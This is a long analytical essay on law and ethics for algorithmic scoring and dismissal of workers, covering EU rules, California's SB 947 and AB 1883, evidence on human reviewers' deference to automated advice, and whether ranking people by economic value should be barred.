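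According to Pape, BusinessEurope, the main employers' organisation at EU level, considers job quality in Europe generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness. This argument concerns labour law as a whole, not scoring. Employers have a more specific point about overlapping rules. A firm that buys an AI system to grade its staff may already have to assess data protection risks under the GDPR, and from December 2027 it may also have to follow the AI Act's rules. The Parliament would add consultation and a separate health and safety assessment. This is a lot of work for a shop with 15 employees, but a single assessment covering all these laws would reduce it without removing any protection.

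Academics disagree partly about what human decisions achieve. *Regulating AI at Work* (2026), a policy blueprint from Oxford, recommends prohibiting automated termination in all circumstances. In a letter to colleagues, the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2025), whose team had published an earlier blueprint, wondered whether a legal right to a human decision should exist at all. One reason for doubt is that a person can satisfy such a rule and still decide as badly as a machine. For example, a conscientious reviewer might close a driver's account because of biased ratings.

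The Oxford blueprint also proposes a right to accurate employment decisions based on valid processes. This would help people who are not protected by having a human make the decision. Houston's teachers had a hearing officer but no way to check their scores. Under the proposed right, good workers whom a random ranking flags as low performers could show that the ranking was random. It would be hard to say how accurate a score must be. A one-year teacher score with a reliability of 0.4 contains some information, and a court would have to decide whether that is enough to justify ending a career.

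### Software too simple for the AI Act

The AI Act's definition of AI leaves out many of the most consequential scores, such as Amazon's pick rates, a limit the Commission acknowledged in its reply to the Parliament. The labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano consider the definition too narrow to protect workers.

Simple formulas have an advantage for workers, because anyone with the data can recalculate items per hour, but nobody can recalculate a language model's rating of an adviser's empathy. If the AI Act leads an employer to replace the model with a published formula, staff may be better off. But a simple formula can also be secret, and the pace needed to meet its target can tire or injure workers, however easy the score is to calculate. The Act's definition therefore works reasonably well for risks from opaque models but badly for risks from the target.

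The Parliament avoided the problem by borrowing the Platform Work Directive's definition, which depends on what a system does, not how it works. Aloisi and De Stefano want the Quality Jobs Act to apply across technologies in the same way. They would also require employers to suspend harmful systems and would hold employers responsible for software they buy from others. They doubt consultation is enough, because workers' representatives who hear about a system shortly before its installation can change little. They want unions to bargain with employers over whether to introduce a system and how to design it. The Parliament asked only for consultation, which leaves the final decision to the employer, though countries could go further.

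### Ranking by output remains legal

None of these texts forbids employers from ranking workers by output. The AI Act classes performance evaluation as high-risk, so it is allowed under conditions. The Platform Work Directive limits the data that can be used to rank workers and requires that a human make any decision to close an account. The Parliament considered that employers' use of such technologies should be "meticulously overseen rather than restrained".

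Suppose the insurer uses an AI system to rank 100 clerks by output every quarter and dismisses the bottom ten. It uses no health data and infers no emotions. It tells the clerks about the system, consults their representatives, keeps the logs and records the safety risks. A manager with real authority meets each of the ten, listens to them, and dismisses them all because the company wants a smaller staff. The insurer would probably comply with the AI Act and with most of what the Parliament asked for. Whether the dismissals were fair would depend on national employment law. Many EU countries require a valid reason for dismissal and would not accept last place in a ranking as one.

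The rules on pressure come closest to limiting the ranking itself. The Platform Work Directive already bans automated systems from putting undue pressure on platform employees, and Recommendation 7 would make all employers assess such pressure as a safety risk. A clerk could argue that a ranking with ten dismissals every quarter puts undue pressure on everyone, because ten people would lose their jobs however hard everyone worked. A court that agreed would probably object to the dismissals, and an employer could keep the ranking and use it to offer coaching instead.

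## California's law on automated dismissal

On 30 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which forbids employers to discipline or dismiss someone by relying on software alone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) note in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other US state has such a ban.

### Which systems and decisions it covers

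The law applies to *automated decision systems*. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), these are computational processes that produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, which assists or replaces human judgment and materially affects people. They must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI. "Data analytics" is broad enough to cover most productivity scores, including the insurance clerk's formula of 0.7 times speed plus 0.3 times accuracy, which the EU's AI Act leaves out. But the law excludes calculators, databases and tools that manage logins and access. An insurer could argue that a formula in a spreadsheet is a calculator, though that argument looks weak if the result decides who gets a warning.

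These exclusions could leave out a case that legislators used to justify the bill. The California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947* (2026), an analysis of an early draft, describes a Mr Diallo, who worked in a Los Angeles office on a three-year contract. A manager who was leaving had not renewed the contract in a new computer system. The software marked Diallo as inactive, cancelled his access and emailed an order to escort him from the building. His bosses took three weeks to find the cause, and he lost three weeks' pay. The software had acted on a record that his contract had lapsed, and nobody had scored him, so SB 947 might not apply if the same thing happened in 2027.

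An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss a worker. If it relies primarily on the system, a person must corroborate the decision and the employer must notify the worker. Neither duty applies if it relies on the system less than that. The law does not define "primarily". An employer could give a score 45% of the weight in an appraisal and a manager's rating 55%, but if managers rate almost everyone four out of five, the score in effect determines who comes last.

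### Notice, proof and penalties

An employer that disciplines or dismisses a worker primarily because of a system's output must give the worker a separate, plain-language written notice at the same time as the decision. In the notice, the employer must state that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The worker can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The employer does not have to reveal how the system weighted the data or what the reviewer looked at.

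Once someone shows that an employer used a system to make the decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on review and notice. This is sensible because the employer holds the records. However, the clause applies to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", and "deactivation" is left over from an earlier draft. An employer could argue that the burden of proof does not shift in a dismissal, but a court would probably reject this because the same sentence later mentions termination.

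Workers can't sue under the law. The state's Labor Commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors enforce it, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and the commissioner and prosecutors can also seek court orders, punitive damages and legal costs. If Amazon's 300 or so dismissals in Baltimore had happened in California under this law and each had counted as one violation, the penalties would have come to about $150,000. The total depends heavily on how the commissioner counts violations. Amazon's fine under the state's warehouse quota law ran to millions of dollars at only about $100 per violation, because the commissioner counted tens of thousands of violations.

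A union can waive the whole law in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement covers pay and working conditions and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The law does not specify how much protection is enough, so a weak union might accept vague protection in return for a pay rise. A strong union could use the waiver to negotiate something better than the law provides, such as a say over pick rates.

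### What legislators removed

SB 947 replaced an earlier bill, SB 7, which Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Bills to Watch in the Next Two Weeks* (2025) describes SB 7 as requiring detailed advance notice whenever an employer used AI in hiring or employment decisions. In his veto message, quoted by HR Dive, Newsom objected that this would burden businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" and that the bill failed to address misuse directly. SB 7 already included the ban on sole reliance and, according to Fisher Phillips' *12 California Bills Employers Should Watch as State Lawmakers Sign Off* (2025), required a human reviewer for decisions based primarily on a system.

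McNerney introduced SB 947 in February 2026 without the advance notice, but its first drafts were still much stronger than the final law. In the spring, the duty to investigate applied even when software only assisted a decision, but by June it applied only when the employer relied primarily on software. The table compares the June draft, as summarised in the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), with the text Newsom signed.

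| | June 2026 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal, deactivation | Discipline, dismissal |
| Reviewer's task | Independent investigation | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| Customer ratings as the only or main input | Banned for employment-related decisions | Allowed |
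| Worker's access to data | Copy of the past 12 months | Description |
| Worker can sue | Yes | No |

The changes matter most to people like Uber's drivers. California classes most app-based drivers as independent contractors, so the law does not protect a driver who loses an account because some passengers dislike their accent. The law does cover employees, but it now lists "relevant online customer reviews" among the evidence a reviewer can use, so a hotel could corroborate a receptionist's low average rating with the same reviews that produced it.

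One changed word also weakened the protection of union members. The June draft forbade employers to use a system to "predict or take adverse action" against workers for exercising their legal rights. The final law changed "or" to "and". Read literally, the new wording lets an employer use software to predict who will join a union, as long as the employer does not act against them. The EU's Platform Work Directive bans such predictions.

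The most important amendments, shown in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), remove the "independent investigation" from the review and let the reviewer corroborate the decision with the data "collected or used to produce" the output, or with other relevant information. Some employers' lawyers have read the duty more strictly. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) says a manager will need to review appraisals, personnel files, work, peer reviews and interviews. Those sources are optional in the statute, though following the firm's advice would produce a better review.

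In 2019, Amazon defended its system by saying that supervisors could override it. The law goes a little further by requiring a person to check each decision that relies primarily on software. But a reviewer who looks only at the data the software used can find arithmetic errors and will miss anything the software didn't record. If a picker stops scanning for 40 minutes to help a colleague who has fainted, the reviewer will see only a 40-minute gap in the scanner log.

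### Inferring emotions

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1883, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict their emotional state, or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026) gives the full text. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026), an earlier draft would also have banned inferences from the way people walk and from their protected activities. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* notes that a Senate committee removed workers' right to sue from the bill.

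AB 1883 is broader than the EU's ban on inferring emotions, which the European Commission limits to inferences from biometric data. The Californian law defines a surveillance tool as any system that collects employees' communications or behaviour, so software may not infer from a transcript that a call-centre adviser was angry. Grading an adviser's empathy is harder to classify. Checking whether the adviser apologised to a bereaved customer assesses behaviour, while scoring how much the adviser cared infers a feeling. The law also refers to "an individual's emotional state", not an employee's, so an employer that grades advisers by their customers' moods could be breaking it.

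The safety exception is also unclear. The law does not prohibit a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", so a haulage company might claim that it may look for anger in drivers' faces. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described an earlier version that allowed safety tools only if they made no inferences about emotions. The final wording is vaguer, but reading it to permit emotion detection would greatly weaken the ban.

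### Do reviewers catch mistakes?

SB 947 depends on reviewers who are willing and able to disagree with a score. In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner doubted that they often would be. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) quotes his term for the problem, "quasi-automation", in which a person acts as "a basic rubber-stamping mechanism" in an otherwise automated system. The person's approval takes the decision outside rules written for fully automated decisions but changes little else.

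In a 2025 study, Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with CVs of similar quality for 16 occupations, with or without advice from a simulated AI. People who had no advice, or advice from an unbiased AI, chose candidates of different races at equal rates. People advised by an AI that favoured one race favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the advice even though they thought it was poor.

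This shows that advice can introduce a bias that reviewers did not have, but not how a person working with AI compares with either alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments on that question in 2024. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The loss was concentrated in decision-making tasks. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A reviewer is therefore most useful when they know something about the case that the software does not.

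Experience only partly protected radiologists from following wrong suggestions in a 2023 experiment led by Thomas Dratsch. The 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI, and 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%. Like a reviewer who checks a score against the system's own data, the radiologists were looking at the same images that the supposed AI had assessed.

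People may defer to any authoritative advice, not just a machine's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested this in three Dutch experiments, published in 2023, on decisions about renewing teachers' contracts. The 2,854 participants, including 1,345 civil servants, followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. If that holds in companies, replacing the software with a consultant's report would not make reviewers more critical, and a law that covers only software would not address deference to human advice.

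Employers can make review work better, for example by giving reviewers extra information. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical background, both or neither. The background improved their diagnoses, but the predictions did not help on average, partly because the radiologists weighed them badly against what they could see.

The order of steps matters too. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca and colleagues made participants think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by having them decide before seeing its recommendation. These participants accepted fewer wrong recommendations than people who got the advice with an explanation straight away. But participants liked these designs least, so reviewers with a quota of cases might find a way around them.

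The best evidence from real decisions comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score. A 2020 study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff had grounds to doubt the score because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records. They also had the authority to act on their doubts, with a supervisor's approval where required.

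Giving reviewers authority without good information can backfire. In a 2018 paper, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied job tests at 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers. They found that managers who more often hired against the test's recommendation ended up with people who left sooner. This counts against human review, although the study measured how long people stayed, which was the firms' goal, and not whether managers treated applicants fairly.

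Reviewers also need time. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation found that people check automated systems less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and training or instructions do not prevent it. Employers' lawyers recommend a trained reviewer, but one who also has to run a shift is likely to miss a lot.

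An employer can test whether its reviewers are paying attention by planting mistakes in the cases they review. Airports test security staff this way, adding images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. A firm could add five false cases to every 50 real ones, such as one where the system counted a worker's training hours as idle time, and see how many the reviewer rejects. This would also show whether a low correction rate, like the one in Poland, means that nobody is checking.

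### Dismissing the clerk

Suppose the insurance clerk with pneumonia works in Sacramento in autumn 2027. Her employer's software recommends dismissing anyone who scores below 85 for three weeks. She has closed 450 files in 15 working days instead of her usual 600, and her score is 81.9. If the software sends her a dismissal letter by itself, her employer breaks the law.

Now suppose that a reviewer spends five minutes with the claims log, confirms the 450 files and their error rate, recalculates the score and gets 81.9 again. The insurer sends the clerk the required notice and dismisses her. It has a good argument that it complied, because the data used to produce the score also supports it. The commissioner could reply that the law requires a person to "corroborate the decision", not just the score, and that a correctly calculated score is no evidence that she should lose her job. But the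 notice has to state only that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the system's output, which fits the insurer's reading better.

A more careful reviewer also opens the personnel file, finds a sick note from the week before the three weeks began, and calls the clerk's manager, who explains that the clerk returned to work too early. If the reviewer concludes that the score is misleading, the insurer may no longer use it to dismiss her. This restriction applies only if the reviewer reaches that conclusion, so a reviewer who never opens the file will not trigger it. The June draft would have required the insurer to investigate independently, which would very likely have uncovered the sick note.

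After the five-minute review, the clerk can ask for a description of her data. It will probably show that she closed 450 files and how many had errors. The June draft would have given her the score itself, the reviewer's evidence and a copy of her data from the previous 12 months, which she could have used to show that she normally closed 40 files a day. She can complain to the commissioner, and the insurer must then show what its reviewer did. If it can't, it risks a $500 penalty and perhaps an order to reinstate her.

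Even after a careful review, the insurer could still dismiss her on the manager's word alone, because California employers usually don't need a reason to dismiss someone. Her best protection would probably be state law on medical leave and disability, which applies whether or not software was involved.

### The employers' objections and the unions' case

The employers' coalition, which includes the California Chamber of Commerce, argued in June that the bill would raise costs, expose even the smallest firms to expensive lawsuits over a mistake, and discourage tools that could reduce bias. Legislators responded to the objection about lawsuits by removing workers' right to sue. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, also opposed the bill.

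The cost of reviews depends on how often an employer disciplines people. In the earlier warehouse example, spending half an hour reviewing each warning would take 20 hours every four weeks under the old system and an hour and a half under the redesigned one. An employer can therefore save money by issuing fewer, better-justified warnings.

The objection about bias is stronger. A manager who uses a score to dismiss someone must corroborate it and send a notice, but a manager who acts on a hunch has to do neither. The law thus makes it slightly easier to dismiss people on weaker evidence. One could correct this by abandoning the rules on software or by requiring a good reason for every dismissal, as Montana does for employees who have finished their probation. The second option would also have helped the federal workers who were dismissed for poor performance in 2025 although nobody had measured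 their performance.

The unions mainly argue that people should not lose their livelihood without a human taking responsibility. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the California Federation of Labor Unions, said the law would "protect the dignity of work". The federation also cited the Resume Builder survey, in which 20% of managers who used AI for staff decisions let it make final decisions without human input. That would be 12% of all managers surveyed, but the survey's loose questions make the figure unreliable. McNerney cited a 2024 national survey in which 63% of Black workers, 52% of Latino workers and 35% of white workers reported automated management at work.

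Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, quotes Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center, who called the law a "breakthrough moment" but said much more remained to be done. Merchant adds that some of the bills were scaled back in compromises to get them passed. In the same week, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required public employers to give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members.

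## Should systems be barred from ranking people by economic value?

Neither California's law nor the EU's rules stop an employer from ranking its staff by what they produce. The argument for barring decision systems from ranking people by economic value has four premises:

1. People have equal worth, which does not depend on their output.
2. Treating people according to an economic ranking denies that worth.
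3. Software makes this treatment worse than it would be in a manager's hands.
4. A legal bar would prevent more harm than it caused.

The argument for barring systems from ranking people by economic value depends on a premise about software and another about harm. Without the first, the bar should also apply to a manager who ranks people by hand. If the premise about harm is dropped, such rankings could be morally wrong and still legal, as most lies are.

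### Equal worth

Kant and the human rights declarations hold that people's worth does not depend on what they produce, and religious teaching on labour mostly agrees. In Matthew's Gospel, a vineyard owner pays men who worked for an hour as much as men who worked all day. In the encyclical *Laborem exercens* (1981), Pope John Paul II wrote that work has value mainly because a person does it, whatever the job. But Leviticus 27 values people in silver for anyone who vowed to give the sanctuary a person's worth: 50 shekels for a man aged 20 to 60, 30 for a woman of that age and 15 for a man over 60. The amounts probably reflect how much work each could do, but they only set the size of a gift, and a priest could lower the sum for someone poor.

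It is harder to explain why worth should be equal. Any capacity that might give people worth, such as moral reasoning, comes in degrees, so people with more of it would seem to be worth more. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls answered that people can have equal status even if they have the capacity to different degrees, just as all points inside a circle are equally inside it, though some are nearer the centre. Infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities might still have too little of the capacity to qualify.

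The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit avoids this problem by basing respect on being human. In *Human Dignity between Kitsch and Deification*, Margalit (2007) argues that respecting people as potential moral legislators, as Kant did, sets the bar too high, while respecting them as potential victims sets it too low. Critics of his view say that species membership is a biological fact with no moral weight. *Dignity as recognition respect*, a paper on three British legal disputes over life support for small children, also argues that people who cannot reason or act for themselves can have dignity. The dispute matters for some hospital patients, but clerks, pickers and drivers have equal worth on any of these accounts.

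In a 2003 editorial in the British Medical Journal, the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin called dignity a useless concept that meant no more in medical ethics than respect for persons or their autonomy. Many people replied, and according to *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020), some misread her claim. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* accepts that "intrinsic value" could replace "dignity", but argues that "autonomy" could not, because then voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate anyone's dignity.

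The argument for a bar works just as well with "equal worth" in place of "dignity". It would be much weaker if it rested on autonomy alone, because an employer could point out that the insurance clerk agreed to the scoring when she signed her contract. Macklin's criticism is still a useful warning to anyone drafting a law, because a ban on "undignified rankings" would leave employers and inspectors guessing what it covered.

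### When a ranking denies equal worth

Margalit's book *The Decent Society* (1996) calls a society decent if its institutions do not humiliate people. *Humiliation and the Politics of Identity* (Lukes, 1997) lists the forms of humiliation the book describes: treating people as if they were animals or machines, taking away their basic control over their lives, and rejecting them from the human family. A warehouse picker who has to keep pace with a scanner might complain of being treated like a machine, and a driver who loses an account overnight might complain of losing basic control.

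For Margalit, an official can humiliate someone without meaning to, which makes the idea easy to apply to software. The test is whether the person has a sound reason to think their self-respect has been injured, not how they feel. Lukes objects that this is easy to judge in extreme cases, such as the torment of prisoners, but that Margalit gives no way to decide disputed ones. Margalit also accepts that it can be right to treat people as numbers or machines, for example in an operating theatre or a sports competition. An employer could say that a sales league table is like a race, but a sprinter who finishes last doesn't usually lose her income, whereas a salesperson ranked last might.

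Lukes prefers to ask whether an institution mistreats people for what they are, such as their sex or age, rather than for what they do. By this test, ranking salespeople by sales is acceptable, while the Austrian employment service's deductions for women, mothers and people over 50 are suspect. However, the test is little help in judging harsh treatment based on what people do, such as dismissing someone for a slow month.

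In 1999 the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised theories of justice on which the state should compensate people for having few talents. She imagined the state enclosing a letter with each cheque to explain that the recipient's abilities were too meagre to earn much. The money would help, but the reason for paying it would be insulting even if the state never sent the letter. Philosophers use the term *expressive harm* for the wrong a policy does to people through the attitude it expresses towards them, apart from its other effects. If Anderson is right, keeping a ranking secret does not make it acceptable.

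Anderson borrows a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, under which a reason for an economic arrangement must still justify it when any participant gives that reason to any other. Sales commission passes, since an employer can tell a salesperson, "Your colleague earned more commission because she sold more." Choosing patients by their future earnings fails, since a hospital could not justify it by telling a patient, "We are treating the man in the next bed because he will earn more than you." The test is harder to apply to forced ranking, where an employer might tell a worker, "Your work was good enough, but somebody had to come last."

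Opponents of a bar say that wages and promotions appraise people's work, not their worth. Anderson largely agrees. Her idea of equality allows incentive pay, and it allows a society to make an income conditional on work, provided that people are able to work and can find a job. It requires that nobody fall below what they need to take part in society as an equal. She is more sceptical about measuring each person's contribution, because what one person produces depends on the work of others. The basketball player Michael Jordan, for example, could not have scored so many baskets if nobody had swept the court. This is a good reason not to treat a wage as a measure of someone's contribution to society, but it doesn't prevent a fair comparison of two workers who do the same task with the same equipment.

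Using an economic ranking to decide who gets something people can claim simply as people, such as medical care, therefore denies their equal worth. Basing a ranking on who people are may also deny it. Most rankings at work involve neither, so the second premise is too broad.

### The case for merit

Defenders of merit can also argue that measuring results protects people who have no connections. Wooldridge (2021), a British journalist, argues that the rise of meritocracy opened opportunities to marginalised groups. He admits that something has gone wrong, since the 7% of British pupils who attend private schools get more than 30% of the places at Oxford and Cambridge. He blames money, family connections and favouritism, not objective tests, and wants employers to use standardised tests much more when filling competitive jobs.

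Evidence from American schools supports him. A large school district in Florida used to rely mainly on parents and teachers to suggest pupils for its gifted programme. When it began testing every child, it found many more poor, Black and Hispanic pupils who met the same standard but whose parents and teachers had overlooked them, according to a 2016 study by the economists David Card and Laura Giuliano.

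Michael Sandel, a political philosopher at Harvard, accepts part of this. In PIDE's *A Conversation With Michael Sandel*, he says that merit is better than cronyism or inherited privilege, and that he wants a well-qualified surgeon and pilot. He objects to treating merit as the definition of justice, because then the winners believe they deserve everything they have and the losers have nobody to blame but themselves. In *What Liberals Get Wrong About Work*, Sandel (2020) quotes Michael Young, the British sociologist who coined the word "meritocracy", about the people such a society judges to have no merit: "No underclass has ever been left as morally naked as that."

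On this view, a more accurate score could do more harm to a worker's self-respect. The clerk can dismiss a bad score if she knows it ignores her pneumonia. If it allowed for her illness, the mix of files and everything else, she would have no excuse left. Defenders of merit must also answer Rawls, who denied that anyone deserves to be born with useful talents. *No sacred cows*, a review of Wooldridge's book in The Spectator Australia, finds his answer to Rawls less convincing than his account of what has gone wrong.

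One way to avoid this problem is to deny that pay reflects merit. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a wage shows what other people will pay for the product of someone's work, and need not reflect their effort or what they morally deserve. Sandel finds the distinction "vanishingly thin", because someone on a high wage can still feel superior and someone on a low wage can still feel humiliated. In *Markets, merit and the dignity of labour* (2022), the economist Sugden replies that Sandel confuses economic facts with moral values. Sugden argues that people tend to take pride in any kind of success, and that neither markets nor Hayek is to blame for this.

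Sugden also points out that rewarding good work does not require a contest. A young woman who wants to drive a truck can hope that reliable drivers earn more and get more demanding jobs, without competing against other drivers the way sales staff compete to be "salesperson of the month". An employer can therefore keep most of the benefits of rewarding merit without ranking workers. The exception is when places are limited, such as a single post as head of department, and someone has to compare the candidates.

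Sandel proposes *contributive justice*, which means giving people the chance to earn recognition by producing what others need. In his 2020 book, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Contributive Justice* (2024), he writes that workers left behind by globalisation had stagnant wages and also feared becoming obsolete. He denies that wages measure the value of a contribution. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher earns far more by making methamphetamine, but Sandel sees no reason to think the drug contributes more to society than the lessons did.

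If wages don't measure the value of a contribution, someone has to judge it. The economist Daron Acemoglu raised this problem in a conversation with Sandel that Gardels reports in *The Quest For Contributive Justice*. Acemoglu fears that intellectual elites would decide, as when governments subsidise opera and tax heavy metal. Sandel would leave the judgment to democratic debate. The Seattle dialysis committee shows what can go wrong when citizens judge other people's contributions, but its members were anonymous and unelected, so it was hardly the public debate Sandel has in mind.

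Sandel's proposal also offers little to people who cannot work. He quotes Martin Luther King telling striking refuse collectors that they were as significant as doctors, because without them disease would spread. King's argument is about the value of the work, so it does not apply to a man who has been too ill to work for twenty years. That man's equal worth has to rest on something other than his contribution.

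### What software adds

Managers ranked people long before they had software, but software can do it on a larger scale, more constantly and more secretly, and the results are easier to reuse.

When many employers use the same software, its mistakes can fall repeatedly on the same people. Suppose 1,000 good applicants each apply to ten employers, and every employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers' mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software, they all reject the same 200 people. The total number of wrong rejections is 2,000 in both cases. Computer scientists call this reliance on shared software *algorithmic monoculture*. The real difference is smaller, because human recruiters share prejudices too and companies adjust software to their own needs.

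The pooled studies of monitoring linked constant measurement to slightly more stress. Software need not be secretive. The Austrian model's weights were public, whereas a manager's reasons for disliking someone rarely are. Reuse is a greater danger with software. A manager's opinion can follow a worker through references and gossip, but a score can reach a bank or a landlord where nobody knows that the worker had pneumonia for three weeks of the period it covered.

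Human discretion can also be unfair to people whose results are good. In experiments published in 2010, Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard asked people with managerial experience to award bonuses to employees of an imaginary company. When the researchers described the company as rewarding merit, participants gave men larger bonuses than women with equally good performance reviews. A formula that tied the bonus to the review would have prevented this, although it could not have corrected a biased review.

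Software makes some rankings worse, mainly when many employers share one system or when scores are used outside the workplace. These problems are reasons to restrict secrecy and reuse, but they do not justify a bar that applies only to software and leaves managers free to act on a hunch.

### What a bar would cost

A bar would harm people who are not on the list. If one of the insurer's twenty clerks is lazy and handles 20 claims a day instead of 40, the other nineteen each have to handle about one more, which takes about 13 minutes. They could fairly ask the insurer to find out who is responsible. Customers, patients and pupils also depend on someone noticing incompetent work. In Washington, D.C., pupils' results improved when teachers with low ratings left.

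Workers sometimes need comparisons of economic value to show that they are underpaid. A saleswoman who suspects that she earns less than men who sell less cannot prove it without each person's sales and pay figures. European law on equal pay requires employers to compare jobs by value, looking at skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. In 2010 thousands of women who worked for Birmingham City Council, many of them as cooks, cleaners and carers, won a case against it over bonuses that went to men in jobs on the same pay grade, such as refuse collection. The council's grading ranked jobs, not people, but a carelessly worded bar might still affect it.

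A bar would also do less good than it seems. It would not stop a warehouse from holding every worker to the same exhausting standard, and employers could evade it by setting a fixed standard just high enough that the bottom ten of 100 clerks would have missed it last quarter.

But employers would not always lose output by giving up rankings. The furniture salespeople who were no longer told their rank sold more. In medicine and public assistance, where an economic ranking can deprive people of things they need to live, a bar would prevent serious harm with little loss of output. Whether a bar would do more good than harm therefore depends on what the law forbids.

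### Four possible rules

A legislature could choose a broad bar or a narrower one. It could forbid any ranking of persons, forbid the use of a score outside the work it measures, forbid employers and agencies to rely solely or primarily on a score, or forbid them to take away basic goods because of one. We can test each rule on four cases:

- A salesperson earns a commission of 5% of whatever she sells.
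- A hospital compares the number of a heart surgeon's patients who die with the number expected from how ill they were, and may stop the surgeon from operating.
- A disabled worker in the United States packs 15 boxes an hour, while experienced workers without a disability pack 60 and earn $16 an hour. Under a 1938 law, an employer with a federal certificate can pay in proportion to output, which here means $4 an hour.
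- A benefits office predicts each claimant's chance of finding work and offers expensive courses only to those above a threshold, as Austria's employment service planned to do.

| Rule | Sales commission | Surgeon's record | Lower wage | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking of persons | Allowed, without a prize for the top seller | Barred if the expected deaths come from other surgeons' results | Barred, since pay depends on a comparison with others | Barred, and so is priority for those in most need |
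| No use outside the work measured | Allowed | Allowed, but the next hospital may not see it | Allowed | Barred only if the score comes from an earlier job |
| No sole or primary reliance | Barred unless someone weighs other evidence | Allowed after a proper review | Allowed after a proper review | Allowed if a counsellor really decides |
| No loss of basic goods | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if the worker cannot live on the total income | Barred if the course counts as a basic good |

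The clearest problem with banning all ranking of people is that hospitals could not compare surgeons' death rates, so they would not know how many deaths to expect. If an average surgeon performs 150 operations a year, each with a 2% risk of death, we expect three deaths, but there is an 8% chance of six or more. A hospital should therefore not suspend anyone over a single year's figures. Over three years, the chance that an average surgeon has at least twice the expected number of deaths falls to about 0.5%, so such a record is a good reason to investigate.

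Rankings can also harm patients. In 2003 the economist David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart surgery, sicker patients had worse results, partly because surgeons and hospitals had a reason to avoid difficult cases. This is an argument for changing how hospitals use and publish the figures, not for abandoning them.

The rule would work better if it covered only rankings by economic value. Hospitals could still compare death rates, and agencies could still give priority to those in most need, but the Austrian plan would be illegal, as would the American hospital program that used predicted cost as a stand-in for illness. The rule would be hard to apply, though, because almost any measure of work can be a proxy for economic value. A company could argue that a driver's star rating measures politeness, while the driver could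 argue that it measures how much money they bring in.

A ban on **using a score outside the work it measures** would stop the clerk's bank from raising her interest rate because of her claims record, whether or not the insurer's software counted as AI. But it could hide a dangerous surgeon's record. In 2012 a hospital near Dallas let the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch resign after operations that had left one patient dead and another paralysed. He went on to harm other patients at another hospital, and later received a life sentence for injuring a patient. The ban would need an exception for the same kind of work elsewhere, but that would also let one warehouse use a worker's low picking rate from another.

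This rule would not change the $4 wage, because the employer uses the packing score to set pay for packing. The rule would help more if it also barred employers from basing pay on anything other than the work. In 2012 an Australian court found that the government's wage assessment tool discriminated against two men with intellectual disabilities. The tool measured their output but also scored their answers to interview questions, which put them at a disadvantage.

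A ban on **sole or primary reliance on a score** suits the surgeon best, because a reviewer might find that four of the six patients who died were people nobody else would operate on. It suits the salesperson worst, because she wants the company to pay exactly 5% and would gain nothing from a manager weighing other evidence, especially one who tends to give men more. For the disabled worker, a reviewer can time the job again and find that the pace was 18 boxes an hour, which raises the wage to $4.80. The raise is useful, but the reviewer cannot question whether anyone should work for such a wage. In the benefits office, the rule fails if counsellors accept the prediction without question, as Polish clerks nearly always did.

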